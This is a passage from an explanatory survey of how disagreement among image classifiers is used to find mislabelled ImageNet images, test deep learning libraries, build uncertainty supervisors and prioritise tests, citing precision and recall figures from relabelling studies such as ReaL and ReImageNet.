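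The opposite can happen with an image like the kneepad. Faced with a white patch, four networks might each spread their probability over hundreds of classes and still have the same class narrowly in front. Each network's entropy would then be high while their vote entropy was zero. (The paper doesn't give the top answers for this image, so we don't know whether it happened here.)

The laptop problem shows the limits of vote entropy most clearly. On the second image, all four networks answer "notebook" and the label is "laptop". Both are right, but vote entropy is zero because the networks agree. Liem and Panichella found the problem because the same mismatch with the label recurred across many images. Still, we can't tell from two images how the networks voted on the other 48 laptops. The total of 114 could come from networks that nearly always agree or from networks that often split. If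 they often split, vote entropy would have flagged some of these images too.

All four networks give "laptop" a probability of at least 0.96 for the first laptop image, which is puzzling because they should give each class about half the probability if the two classes really are the same. Liem and Panichella attribute this to the training method, which rewards a network for giving the one recorded label a probability of 1 even when other classes are present. This explains only part of the result, because a network that learns from a mixture of two labels should still divide its probability between them, as with the lemons that taggers sometimes called limes. The high probability suggests that the networks either learned a visual cue that went with the label "laptop" in the training data or were overconfident.

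The 2020 study therefore only weakly supports the method as Seca describes it. Liem and Panichella proposed looking where models disagree, but they measured how unsure each model was and how often the models' predictions differed from the label. In both of their patterns for single images, the models behave alike.

### How strong is the evidence?

The findings are based on five images, three failure counts for classes and two counts for pairs. Liem and Panichella chose the images to illustrate the patterns. They set no threshold for "high" or "low" entropy and don't report how many of the 2,269 images fit each description. Another team could rerun the networks and recover the same 2,269 images, but would have to decide for itself which images fit each pattern.

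The paper also has no estimate of precision (the share of flagged images that have a problem) or recall (the share of all problems that the method flags). Checking a random sample of the 2,269 images by eye would have been enough to estimate precision. Recall is harder to estimate because it also requires checking images outside the screened set. Without a second sample, chosen at random or by another method, we also can't tell whether sorting by entropy saves a reviewer time.

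The four networks come from two families, so they are less varied than four unrelated networks would be. Simonyan and Zisserman explain in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) that training the deeper VGG networks from random weights was difficult at the time, so they trained a shallower network first and copied seven of its layers into the deeper ones as a starting point. VGG16 and VGG19 therefore began with some of the same weights. For the velvet image, their top answers differ, but their five most probable classes are the same in a different order. Counting them as two separate votes probably overstates how much they disagree.

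*Confident Learning* (2019) had already described a method for finding label errors that the 2020 study could use for comparison. The method trains a single type of network several times, so that every image gets a prediction from a copy that wasn't trained on it. It then compares this prediction with a threshold for each class. If the threshold for dogs is 0.8 and the network gives an image labelled "fox" a 0.9 probability of being a dog, the method counts the image as a mislabelled dog.

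To measure how well this works, its developers changed 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tried to find the changed ones. Of the labels flagged by the central version of the method, 67% to 78% had been changed (precision), and it found 84% to 91% of all the changed labels (recall). Real errors are harder to score because there is no list of correct answers. People checked a random 500 of the ImageNet training images flagged by one version, and 58% had a wrong label, several objects or a class problem like the laptop one. No comparable measurement exists for the four patterns.

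The same work offers some support for counting pairs. The ten largest confusions in the training set included the two maillot classes, tub and bathtub, and projectile and missile. The last two pairs are also in Liem and Panichella's list of synonyms. A plain count of confusions ranked such pairs in much the same order as the more elaborate method. But this count came from one type of network and used no entropy, so the 2020 study may not have needed four models to get its most convincing result.

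Laptop and notebook are missing from those ten, possibly because the validation images differ from the training images, sometimes greatly. ImageNet's makers collected the validation images up to three years later. Kisel and colleagues found that the training images for "canoe" are mostly canoes, while every validation image in the class shows a kayak. A confusion that four networks share on validation images may therefore come partly from a change in the pictures, which would not show in the label or the dictionary.

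Liem and Panichella call their approach semi-automatic. They think such heuristics let a reviewer search more data and put the likeliest problems first, but a person still has to decide whether something is a problem, and the answer depends on the application. They accept that having the right label among the top five predictions was good enough for an academic contest. But they would distrust even a system with a perfect top-1 score on ImageNet in a self-driving car, because it would have learned to give one confident answer to pictures that have several valid ones.

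## How is model disagreement used to test deep learning software?

Software engineers used differential testing to find faults in programs long before Liem and Panichella applied the idea to ImageNet. The method compares the outputs of several implementations, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. This makes it useful when the right answer is hard to determine, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. But a difference doesn't show which output is right. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022), a comparison of testing techniques, lists this as one of the method's two main issues, along with finding test inputs good enough to give confidence in the result.

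What a difference can mean depends on what the tester varies.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What a disagreement may reveal | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software library | The trained model and the input | A bug in a library | Which library is at fault, and whether the difference is only rounding |
| The model | The task and the input | A model's error or an ambiguous input | Which model is wrong, if any |
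| The implementation of a learning algorithm, with the majority's output as the oracle | The algorithm, the training data and the input | A bug in an outvoted implementation | Whether the majority is right |

Unlike the ImageNet study, none of these comparisons uses the label, so a questionable label is missing from the third column.

### One model on several libraries

Deep learning libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, carry out a network's arithmetic. A network with fixed weights should give nearly the same output on both, so a large difference suggests a bug in the software. According to *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), CRADLE was the first tool to search for bugs this way with publicly available models. Later tools, including Audee, also alter the networks or their inputs to test more of the library. They report an input if it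 crashes some libraries but not others, if only some return an invalid number, or if the outputs differ by more than a set threshold. According to Seca, Audee found 26 previously unknown bugs.

Seca also writes that a discrepancy found by CRADLE may mean that a label is inconsistent, so a person must still distinguish this from a library fault. A discrepancy can only indicate a bad label indirectly, because changing the label would not change either output. For example, if a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.45001 and "sofa" 0.44999, a rounding difference could reverse their order. The changed top answer would then suggest that the picture is ambiguous rather than that the library is faulty.

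It is often hard to tell whether a small difference between results comes from rounding or from a bug. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) looked for crashes and for differences between results on CPUs and GPUs. It found 26 bugs, of which developers have confirmed 18. Developers rejected one report because they expected slight differences in arithmetic between the two numerical libraries involved. Comparing results with another program can help locate a fault. When TensorFlow's results differed between CPU and GPU but PyTorch's did not, the testers concluded that the fault was in TensorFlow's own code, since both programs rely on the same underlying GPU library.

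Mu and colleagues criticize older tools for altering networks with too few constraints. The altered networks often fail because of their own faults, which causes many false alarms, and developers ignored most of the defects that these tools reported. Mu and colleagues ran such tools, with some improvements, on 23 models and found 39 distinct defects. Developers confirmed 31 and have fixed eight. The existing tools mostly found crashes and invalid numbers, often duplicates, and rarely found a difference between two valid outputs. Disagreement between valid outputs therefore contributes less to library testing than one might expect.

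Recent work applies the same comparison to compilers and language-model training. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) compares a model run directly with the same model after a compiler has optimised it for speed. The compiler should change only the speed, so both versions should give matching numbers or both should fail. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compares how a language model learns on two separate sets of software. Differences here are harder to judge because training is partly random, so two correct systems need not match exactly. For machine learning outside deep learning, Herbold and Tunkel (2022) concluded that differential testing has limited potential. They thought it could still help people who know the implementations well, especially if they count only significant differences.

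### Several models on one input

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) checked the outputs of different models against one another, reasoning that if one self-driving car turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. Their tool, also called DeepXplore, creates such cases rather than searching a dataset for them. Suppose two networks agree that a picture shows a car. The tool calculates how small changes to the picture would affect each network's output, then alters the picture step by step to keep one network's probability for "car" high while lowering the other's. It also favours pictures that activate neurons other tests have left inactive, so that it doesn't keep finding the same fault.

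Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets and found thousands of inputs that caused incorrect behaviour, about one per second on average. One driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. Retraining networks on the generated inputs improved their accuracy by up to 3%.

Disagreement is good evidence of a fault here because the change to the input shouldn't affect the right answer. Darkening an image of a road doesn't change which way the road bends, so if two networks steer in opposite directions, at least one is wrong. But if both steered into the guardrail, comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

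This reasoning is weaker when the change moves a picture towards another class. The method in Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, compresses a picture into a short code, moves the code a limited distance towards that of a picture from another class, and turns the result back into a picture. In tests with two networks, any difference between their answers counts as a fault. On five datasets and ten networks, the method exposed more faults than earlier methods for the same testing effort. But if a handwritten 8 moves far enough towards a 9, it can be read as either, and then neither network is at fault. Duan and colleagues found that the new pictures had drifted little from the originals, but they checked this only in their tests of single networks, so their count for pairs of networks is safest to read as a count of disagreements.

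### Majority vote as a substitute oracle

With three or more implementations, a tester can treat the most common output as correct. In *Multiple-Implementation Testing of Supervised Learning Software*, Srisakaokul, Wu and colleagues (2018) did this with independently written programs for the same learning algorithm. They argued that most of the programs may give the expected output for an input even if all of them have faults. The method works if the faults affect different inputs.

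When several programs implement the same algorithm, the algorithm largely determines what they should predict from the same training data. A program that disagrees with the majority therefore probably has a bug, unless the algorithm leaves a choice open, such as how to break a tie. Separately trained networks have no such shared specification and can give different answers even when their code is correct, so a vote among them is evidence about the input but only weak evidence about the code.

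A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model voting. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, two others are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 88.9% of the time, so using the vote instead of the best model would raise the error rate from 5% to 11.1%.

The same idea appears in software tests written by language models. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* describes a method that compares a program's output with the outputs of its variants. The oracle is the most frequent output among the variants that disagree with the program. It therefore always differs from the program's output, so it is useful only if there is some other reason to suspect a fault.

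### Supervisors that reject uncertain inputs

Developers can also use uncertainty after a system goes into service. A component called a run-time supervisor blocks any prediction whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The system then does something safer, such as stopping a car at the roadside or passing a medical image to a doctor.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that developers can't know all the errors a system will meet in use. They therefore set the supervisor's threshold by its false-alarm rate on held-out data, for example by letting it reject about 10% of the inputs that the network gets right. A supervisor that rejects nearly everything would let few errors through but would be useless, so they combine the accuracy on accepted inputs, *a*, with the share of inputs accepted, *r*, as 2*ar*/(*a* + *r*).

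They compared single networks with deep ensembles of 50 networks. The best score for ensembles was the variation ratio, which is the share of networks whose top answer differs from the ensemble's. Like vote entropy, it depends only on the votes, but it does not reflect how the remaining votes are divided. With four networks, a two-to-two split and a two-to-one-to-one split both score 0.5.

Weiss and Tonella ranked 15 methods in 18 combinations of dataset, data quality and threshold, with 1 as the best rank. The ensemble's variation ratio, which is based on counting the models' votes, had an average rank of 2.83. The highest probability from a single network had an average rank of 6.22, compared with 6.08 for the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction and 7.61 for the disagreement term. The ensemble therefore clearly beat a single network's confidence only when the method counted votes.

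The next table gives their results on ordinary test images with the threshold set for 10% false alarms. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy without supervisor | Accuracy on accepted images | Images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One network, highest probability | 82% | 89% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble, variation ratio | 86% | 94% | 83% |
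| Traffic signs | One network, highest probability | 79% | 96% | 74% |
| Traffic signs | Ensemble, variation ratio | 81% | 97% | 77% |
| MNIST | One network, highest probability | 97% | about 100% | 88% |
| MNIST | Ensemble, variation ratio | 97% | 98% | 95% |

The ensemble's advantage is clearest on CIFAR-10. Both supervisors accept 83% of the images, but 6% of the ensemble's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 11% for the single network. Part of this gain comes from the ensemble being more accurate even before any images are rejected. On MNIST, the ensemble gets a better combined score (0.97 against 0.93) because it rejects fewer images, although it lets more errors through. The networks probably all agree on most digits, and a threshold on their votes can't separate unanimous cases from each other. Weiss and Tonella also warn that the variation ratio takes few distinct values in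 a small ensemble, so developers can't set the threshold precisely. With the other scores, about 20 networks were enough.

### Choosing which inputs to label first

Test prioritisation uses similar scores to decide which unlabelled inputs people should label first, so that they find a model's errors early. The usual measure of how good an order is is the average percentage of faults detected, which is about 50% for a random order and higher if the errors come early.

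*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared 39 test prioritization methods on three image datasets and a set of film reviews, with 100 newly trained networks for each dataset. Simple scores from one network did best overall. The network's highest probability and its entropy both scored 98.2% on ordinary MNIST images, about 71% on CIFAR-10 and 73.5% on the reviews. The tie on the reviews was inevitable because each review is either positive or negative, and with only two classes both measures rank the inputs in the same order.

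The closest method to an ensemble in the comparison was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. With 200 runs per input, it scored 97.4% on ordinary MNIST images but only 60.4% on the reviews. It did better than the simple scores on artificially corrupted digits, at 90.6% against 88.1% for the highest probability, but took 221 seconds instead of one. Because the comparison did not include ensembles, it doesn't show whether independently trained networks would be worth the computation they require.

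Two methods try to improve on a single network's confidence. Ordering tests by confidence puts confident errors late and unsure but correct answers early. To address this, *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) measures how much predictions vary between copies of one network saved during training. This avoids training several networks, but the copies share a starting point, a dataset and part of their training history, so they are much less independent than the networks in an ensemble. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) combines a score for ambiguity with one for how unusual an input is. Its method ranked first against 22 alternatives in 14 of 18 settings and second in the other four.

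Studies like Weiss and Tonella's count every prediction that differs from the label as a fault. A high score therefore tells someone checking labels that a method finds mismatches early, but not what kind of mismatches they are.

### Generated ambiguous images

Ordinary test sets contain too few ambiguous images to show how well a supervisor detects them. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, inspected the 300 MNIST test images to which one network gave the highest entropy and judged only 18 (6%) possibly ambiguous. The others included invalid images and clear digits that the network was unsure about.

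Weiss and colleagues therefore generated ambiguous images with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a few numbers and the other rebuilds the image from them. They used two numbers, so each image corresponded to a point on a plane. A point halfway between the 1s and the 4s should produce an image that could be either. But if one autoencoder learns all ten digits, the line from the 0s to the 7s may pass through the 4s. They avoided this by training a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes and forcing the two classes into clusters with a gap between them.

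Another network estimated each class's probability from a point's position, and these probabilities became the image's label. For example, an image might be labelled 55% a 1 and 45% a 4. To get varied images, Weiss and colleagues sampled more often where a small move changed the picture a lot. They kept a test image only if its two probabilities differed by at most 25 percentage points. This gave 10,000 test images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They also made 20,000 training images for each, with a looser limit of 40 points. They selected images without using any supervisor's score, so the test did not favour any supervisor.

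To check the images, Weiss and colleagues trained networks of four designs on a mixture of ordinary and generated images. The top answer matched the more probable class for only 53% of the ambiguous digits, but one of the top two answers matched it for 98%. For clothing, the figures were 51% and 94%. They also looked at 300 images from each set. Few of the digits were bad, though one was plainly a 0 with a barely visible line inside it. Many of the clothing images overlaid two items to form something that could not exist as a real garment. Weiss and colleagues left a larger study with human judges for later, so there is limited evidence that people would find the images ambiguous.

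They then compared 16 supervisors. Eleven used predicted probabilities or votes from a single network, a network with Monte Carlo dropout, or an ensemble of 20 networks. Another combined predictions made from separate layers of a network. Three measured surprise, which is how much a network's internal activity on an input differed from its activity on the training data. The last treated an image as unfamiliar if an autoencoder rebuilt it badly.

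Each supervisor had to separate ordinary images from ambiguous, corrupted or invalid ones. The invalid images were clothing shown to digit networks and digits shown to clothing networks. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Supervisor | Digits: ambiguous | Digits: corrupted | Digits: invalid | Clothing: ambiguous | Clothing: corrupted | Clothing: invalid |
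|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble, disagreement term | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Surprise (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

An ensemble of 20 networks was no better than a single network at finding ambiguous images. The ensemble helped with corrupted images, but its results on invalid images were mixed. On ambiguous images of clothing, the disagreement term was close to chance, even though the entropy of the same networks' average prediction scored 0.89. This would be expected if each network split its probability between the same two classes.

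Surprise, by contrast, was excellent on invalid images but rated ambiguous images as less unusual than ordinary ones. It also did better than a single network's entropy on adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to fool a network (0.94 against 0.79 for digits). Weiss and colleagues did not test the ensembles on adversarial images because the attacks target a single network. They conclude that developers need several kinds of supervisor to catch every type of problem.

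The networks that gave good results on ambiguous images had been trained on thousands of similar ones. Weiss and colleagues did this so that the test images would be ambiguous but not unfamiliar. For ambiguous digits, the top two answers of these networks were exactly the two intended classes 95% of the time, compared with 32% for networks trained only on ordinary images. For clothing, the figures were 87% and 14%. Someone checking an ordinary dataset will usually have networks trained only on ordinary images. Ensembles of these networks might disagree more on ambiguous images, because the images would be new to them, but the supervisor experiment did not include such networks.

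## How often is the label wrong when many image classifiers reject it?

Weiss and colleagues knew which of their test images were ambiguous because they had generated them. In a real dataset, someone has to re-examine the images to find out which labels are wrong. Two teams have done this for ImageNet's validation set, and Guo used their work to check how often the recorded label is wrong when many classifiers reject it.

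Guo counts misses, so this score is label-based and is not an entropy. If 66 classifiers all miss a label, the count is 66 whether they all give the same answer (a vote entropy of 0 bits) or 66 different answers (just over 6 bits).

### The images that all 66 classifiers miss

The 66 classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels and range in accuracy from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 88.4% (a version of BEiTv2). Each one classifies the centre of the picture and fails if its top answer differs from the original label. All 66 fail on 1,892 of the 50,000 images, or 3.8%.

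Guo's main source of corrected labels is ReImageNet (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*). The ReImageNet labels are enough to decide whether the original label is right for 1,833 of the 1,892 images. The original label is wrong for 61% of these, compared with 11.1% for the whole set. Counting the other 59 images as all right or all wrong would make the figure 60% or 63%. Using ReaL, an older relabelling, it is 69%.

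Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a network may have predicted one of the others. In only 11% is the label correct, the picture of a single object, and every network's prediction a class that isn't present. People who build difficult tests want to collect these hard cases. The remaining 2% or so are probably pictures of single objects for which some network predicted a duplicate class, such as "notebook" for a laptop. If we require both relabellings to confirm that a picture shows only its labelled class, just 41 of the 1,892 qualify.

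A label that all 66 networks reject is probably wrong, but replacing every such label automatically would overwrite a correct one about two times in five. Even when the original label is wrong, the replacement might be wrong too. Volkov and colleagues tested ten recent models on images that show a single class and have a wrong original label, and the models predicted the right class for only 36% to 46% of them.

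### How two teams relabelled ImageNet

To make ReaL, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had 19 models propose labels for each image. Five experts labelled 256 images, and the team used their labels to pick six models whose proposals covered 97% of the correct labels. If all six models agreed with an image's original label, the team kept it without human review. If at least one model disagreed, the image went to human raters, even when all six agreed on a different label. This left 24,889 images to review.

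Five crowd workers looked at each of these images with up to eight proposed classes at a time and answered yes, no or maybe for each class. Beyer and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates how often each rater errs. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth rater, because that label drew indirectly on expert websites. 3,163 images ended up with no accepted label, and Guo counts their original labels as wrong.

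Skipping half the images saved a lot of work, but it assumes that a label is right if all six models predict it. ReaL therefore can't reveal a wrong label that all six models have learned to predict, so it is a poor source for estimating how many errors a model-based screen misses.

ReImageNet doesn't have this gap, because its seven annotators went through all 50,000 images. Volkov and colleagues trained the annotators and gave them related classes in groups. Before labelling, the annotators studied pictures of each class and wrote a working definition. They then drew a box around every object that stood out at first glance. The original plan was to box every object, but some were only a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked.

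The annotators weren't wildlife experts and relied on online resources for difficult species. They changed one "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after an image search led to a biologist based in Utah. They also saw boxes and class names suggested by models, and Volkov and colleagues warn that these suggestions may have influenced them. The team estimates that about 12% of the labels are wrong. Guo excludes the 2% of images with an unsure annotation and gets 11.1%.

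The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images that ReImageNet decides.

| | Right under ReaL | Wrong under ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under ReImageNet** | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| **Wrong under ReImageNet** | 2,402 | 3,008 |

Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because both relabellings accept most labels. Two teams that rejected the same numbers of labels at random would agree on 77% of images. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one relabelling rejects, both reject only 31%.

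ReaL and ReImageNet agree more often on images that classifiers get wrong. ReaL rejects 56% of the labels that ReImageNet rejects in a random sample, but 82% of those it rejects among images that eight classifiers all get wrong. The finding that most of the 1,892 labels are wrong is therefore more secure than the error rate for the whole set.

### Precision and recall

The 61% is the screen's precision. Its recall, the share of all wrong labels that it catches, follows from a short identity. Suppose a dataset has *N* images and a share *π* of them have a wrong label. If a share *c* of the wrongly labelled images survive the screen, the survivors include *cπN* wrong labels. If a share *f* of all images survive, there are *fN* survivors in total. The share of wrong labels among the survivors, *θ*, is therefore

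θ = πc / f

Here *π* is 11.1%, *f* is 3.8% and *θ* is 61%, so recall, *c*, is about 21%. ReImageNet rejects 5,410 labels. The screen keeps about 1,120 of them and discards the other 4,290 or so. With ReaL's figures, recall is about 17%.

Looser screens catch more errors but also flag more correct labels. The last column below comes from the identity, and the other figures are Guo's.

| An image survives if | Images kept | Labels wrong (precision) | Wrong labels caught (recall) |
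|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 misses it | 23.5% | 27.6% | 58% |
| At least 40 of 66 classifiers miss it | 14.6% | 38% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 miss it | 11.5% | 42% | 43% |
| All 66 miss it | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

Even the loosest of these screens misses 42% of the wrong labels, because ResNet-50's top answer for those images matches the wrong label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, describes how this can happen. Many errors in that collection follow a pattern because nobody had specified where one category ended and the next began. A model trained on such labels learns the mistaken convention and is confident in the wrong answer.

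Requiring more classifiers to reject a label makes the screen miss more wrong labels. Guo estimates that each time the stricter requirement halves the number of flagged images, the share of them with wrong labels rises by a factor of 1.34. The remaining half then contains 67% as many wrong labels as before (0.5 × 1.34), so each halving loses about a third of the errors that the screen had caught.

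Whether these images are worth checking depends on how much time the reviewer has. Checking all 1,892 would find about 1,150 wrong labels, if the undecided images have the same error rate as the rest. Extending the check to all 5,735 images whose labels at least 50 classifiers reject would find about 1,250 more. About a third of the added images would be mislabeled, which is still three times the rate for images picked at random.

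Another screen for label errors also had low recall. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used Confident Learning to flag suspicious ImageNet labels, and crowd workers then checked them. This gave an error rate of 6%. But when experts looked at a sample of the unflagged labels, they judged about 16% of them wrong, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. The original procedure had therefore found only about 30% of the errors.

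The base rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Pervasive Label Errors* includes images that need more than one label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) is much stricter. It lists an image as possibly mislabelled only if no annotator selected the recorded label, and finds only 150 such images in 10,000. The 21% recall is therefore specific to ReImageNet's definition of a wrong label.

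### Does it help to count models?

Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label. Of the 1,892 images with the lowest averages, 58% have a wrong label, compared with 61% of the 1,892 that pass the strict screen. The two sets share 77% of their images. A unanimous miss is therefore only slightly better evidence of a wrong label than a low average probability. The ranking is more practical, because a reviewer can work up from the lowest average and stop at any point, whereas the images that pass the screen are all tied at 66 misses.

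Averaging takes 66 networks, but a single accurate network can also help find wrong labels. BEiTv2, the most accurate of the 66, misses 11.6% of the images, and 42% of those have a wrong label. This is almost the same result as for images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers miss. When a weaker network misses an image, the label is less likely to be wrong. Only 18% of the images that AlexNet misses are mislabelled.

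Showing one network several random crops of each image also works. In Guo's fitted curves, when a screen keeps 10% of the images, about 44% of those kept have wrong labels if one network must fail on repeated crops, and about 43% if several networks must each fail once. The share of wrong labels depends more on how many images the screen keeps than on which method it uses.

So counting how many models reject a label is mainly a way to get a short list with high precision. A single model might do as well with less compute, but Guo's comparison doesn't include a ranking by BEiTv2's confidence alone. If that ranking also reached about 60% precision on a list of the same length, the other 65 networks would have added almost nothing.

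### New models and new images

Guo's curve predicts the share of wrong labels from the share of images that remain after screening and the error rate of the whole set. Guo fitted it to screens built from the 66 classifiers, then tested it on screens built from other models. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for the 22 image-text models, and by the same average for the 14 models that were first trained on larger collections. All the screens used the same images, so these results show only that the pattern holds for new models.

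Guo also applied the rules of two published benchmarks to the validation set. ImageNet-D kept images for which none of four models predicted the label. Its rule keeps 10.8% of the validation images, and 41.4% of those have a wrong label, compared with a predicted 41.5%. ImageNet-Hard kept images for which the CLIP model did not predict the label in any of 324 ways of cropping and zooming. Its rule keeps 3.3% of the validation images, and 53.6% of those have a wrong label, compared with a predicted 47.3%.

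The released ImageNet-Hard has a lower error rate than this, partly because its makers accepted some additional answers and removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of the ones Guo could check, every answer the benchmark accepts is wrong. Correcting the answers raises the best model's score only from 64.3% to 65.3% on images that show an ImageNet class. The model gains credit where it was right and the label was wrong, but loses credit where it gave the same wrong answer as the label.

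The curve is less reliable on new images. ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 pictures collected in the same way as the original validation set, and people have relabelled it too. All 66 classifiers miss 726 of these pictures. By the human relabelling, 67% of the 726 have a wrong label, while the curve predicts 46%. The error rate for the whole set is 11.9%, so the identity gives a recall of about 41%, twice the figure for ImageNet. However, when Guo used two vision-language models as judges instead of the human relabelling, the estimate fell to 53%, below that version's prediction of 58%. Most of the pictures that all 66 miss have wrong labels by either standard, but we can't be sure that the curve is too low.

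CIFAR-10 is a much cleaner dataset. Guo compared its labels with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes per image, and found that only 0.8% differ from the most common vote. Some classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled picture, so many of their misses are label errors even though such errors are rare. One of the strictest screens kept 13 images, of which 7 were mislabelled. The whole set has roughly 80 wrong labels, so recall was about 9%. The numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but high precision again came with very low recall.

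The curve fails most clearly on ImageNet-A, which covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's rule to the 10,000 validation images of those classes, using a ResNet-50 that could choose only among the 200. The rule keeps 2.3% of the images. The curve predicts that 60.4% of their labels are wrong, but the measured share is 24.1%. When the network can choose among all 1,000 classes, the rule keeps 6.9% of the images, and 28% of their labels are wrong.

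The identity helps to explain this. Given the 6.5% error rate for these classes, the version with 1,000 classes catches about 30% of the wrong labels, and the version with 200 catches only about 9%. Removing 800 classes prevents many mismatches, and Guo finds that it does so about as often for wrong labels as for correct ones, so the screen keeps fewer images without getting better at selecting errors. For ImageNet-A, people also picked out clear pictures of single objects after the screen. One annotator checked a sample of the released benchmark for Guo and could decide on 140 images. Of those, 10% had wrong labels, about the same rate as in ImageNet.

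### Expert review of a top model's mistakes

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, looked at individual mistakes instead of counting how many models made them. They tested a model with 89.5% accuracy on 20,000 validation images for which earlier reviewers had listed several acceptable labels. The model still made 676 apparent mistakes, which a panel of five people reviewed.

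The panel decided that 298 of these (44%) should not count, because the prediction was correct, the case was unclear or the reference label was faulty. In one case, the model had predicted a taxi, though only the car's yellow colour suggested one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same model of car. Of the remaining 378 mistakes, about 40% were "major", meaning that someone who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, the model labelled a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

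The 44% isn't directly comparable with Guo's figures, since it includes second valid answers as well as wrong labels, but it does show that one round of expert relabelling wasn't enough. When Vasudevan and colleagues tested a second model, 92 of its 198 new predictions were also correct or were for images with a problematic label. They point out that they never reviewed an image if all the models they evaluated had repeated its wrong label, so their review misses these errors, as the screens do.

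### The missing test of entropy

None of these results measures how well entropy across models finds wrong labels, and no published study appears to have used relabelled images to measure what share of the images it flags are mislabelled. The closest study, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026), compared the vote entropy of eight networks with the disagreement among human labellers in CIFAR-10H. The rank correlation was 0.315, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. All eight networks agreed on 83.5% of the images, so vote entropy could not rank those images against each other. But the comparison tests whether entropy finds ambiguous images rather than wrong labels, because people can disagree about an image that is labelled correctly.

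Studies of label errors usually combine entropy with the label. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed a single model during training. Its entropy followed nearly the same course for two pictures of a nevus, a kind of mole, one correctly labelled but hard to classify and the other mislabelled as melanoma. They therefore give the entropy a plus sign when the model's top answer matches the label and a minus sign when it doesn't, then add up the signed values over the training run. A mislabelled picture tends to have a strongly negative total.

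*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) moves ambiguous images down the review list. Its score takes the mismatch between label and prediction and subtracts a measure of ambiguity. If that measure is entropy, the lemon labelled "lime" scores 6.64 − 0.08 = 6.56 bits, while a dog on a sofa, with half the probability on each answer, scores 1 − 1 = 0. High entropy therefore delays an image's review, the opposite of its effect in the 2020 heuristic. This suits a team that wants to correct as many labels as possible, but not one looking for pictures with two valid answers.

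Two other studies are related but don't directly answer the question. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) adds entropy and ensembles to a label-based method, but tests them on errors that the researchers deliberately added to the data. Kuan and Mueller's *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors* uses naturally occurring errors and includes ensembles, but it compares scores for the quality of a given label.

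The missing test could use existing labels. Someone could rank ImageNet's validation images by the vote entropy of Guo's 66 classifiers, take the top 1,892 and calculate the share whose labels ReImageNet rejects. That share could be compared with the 61% for unanimous misses and the 58% for low average confidence. Counting the images with several labelled objects as well would show whether entropy is better at finding ambiguous cases than wrong labels.

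## Does model disagreement find faulty questions in language and vision-language benchmarks?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, whose entries are the reference labels. Some of these labels are wrong, as in ImageNet. A question can also be badly worded, or the software that compares a model's answer with the key can be faulty. Several teams have used the answers of many models to decide which questions people should reread. How well this works depends on how many questions are faulty and how often the models make the same mistake.

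### Questions that at least one model misses

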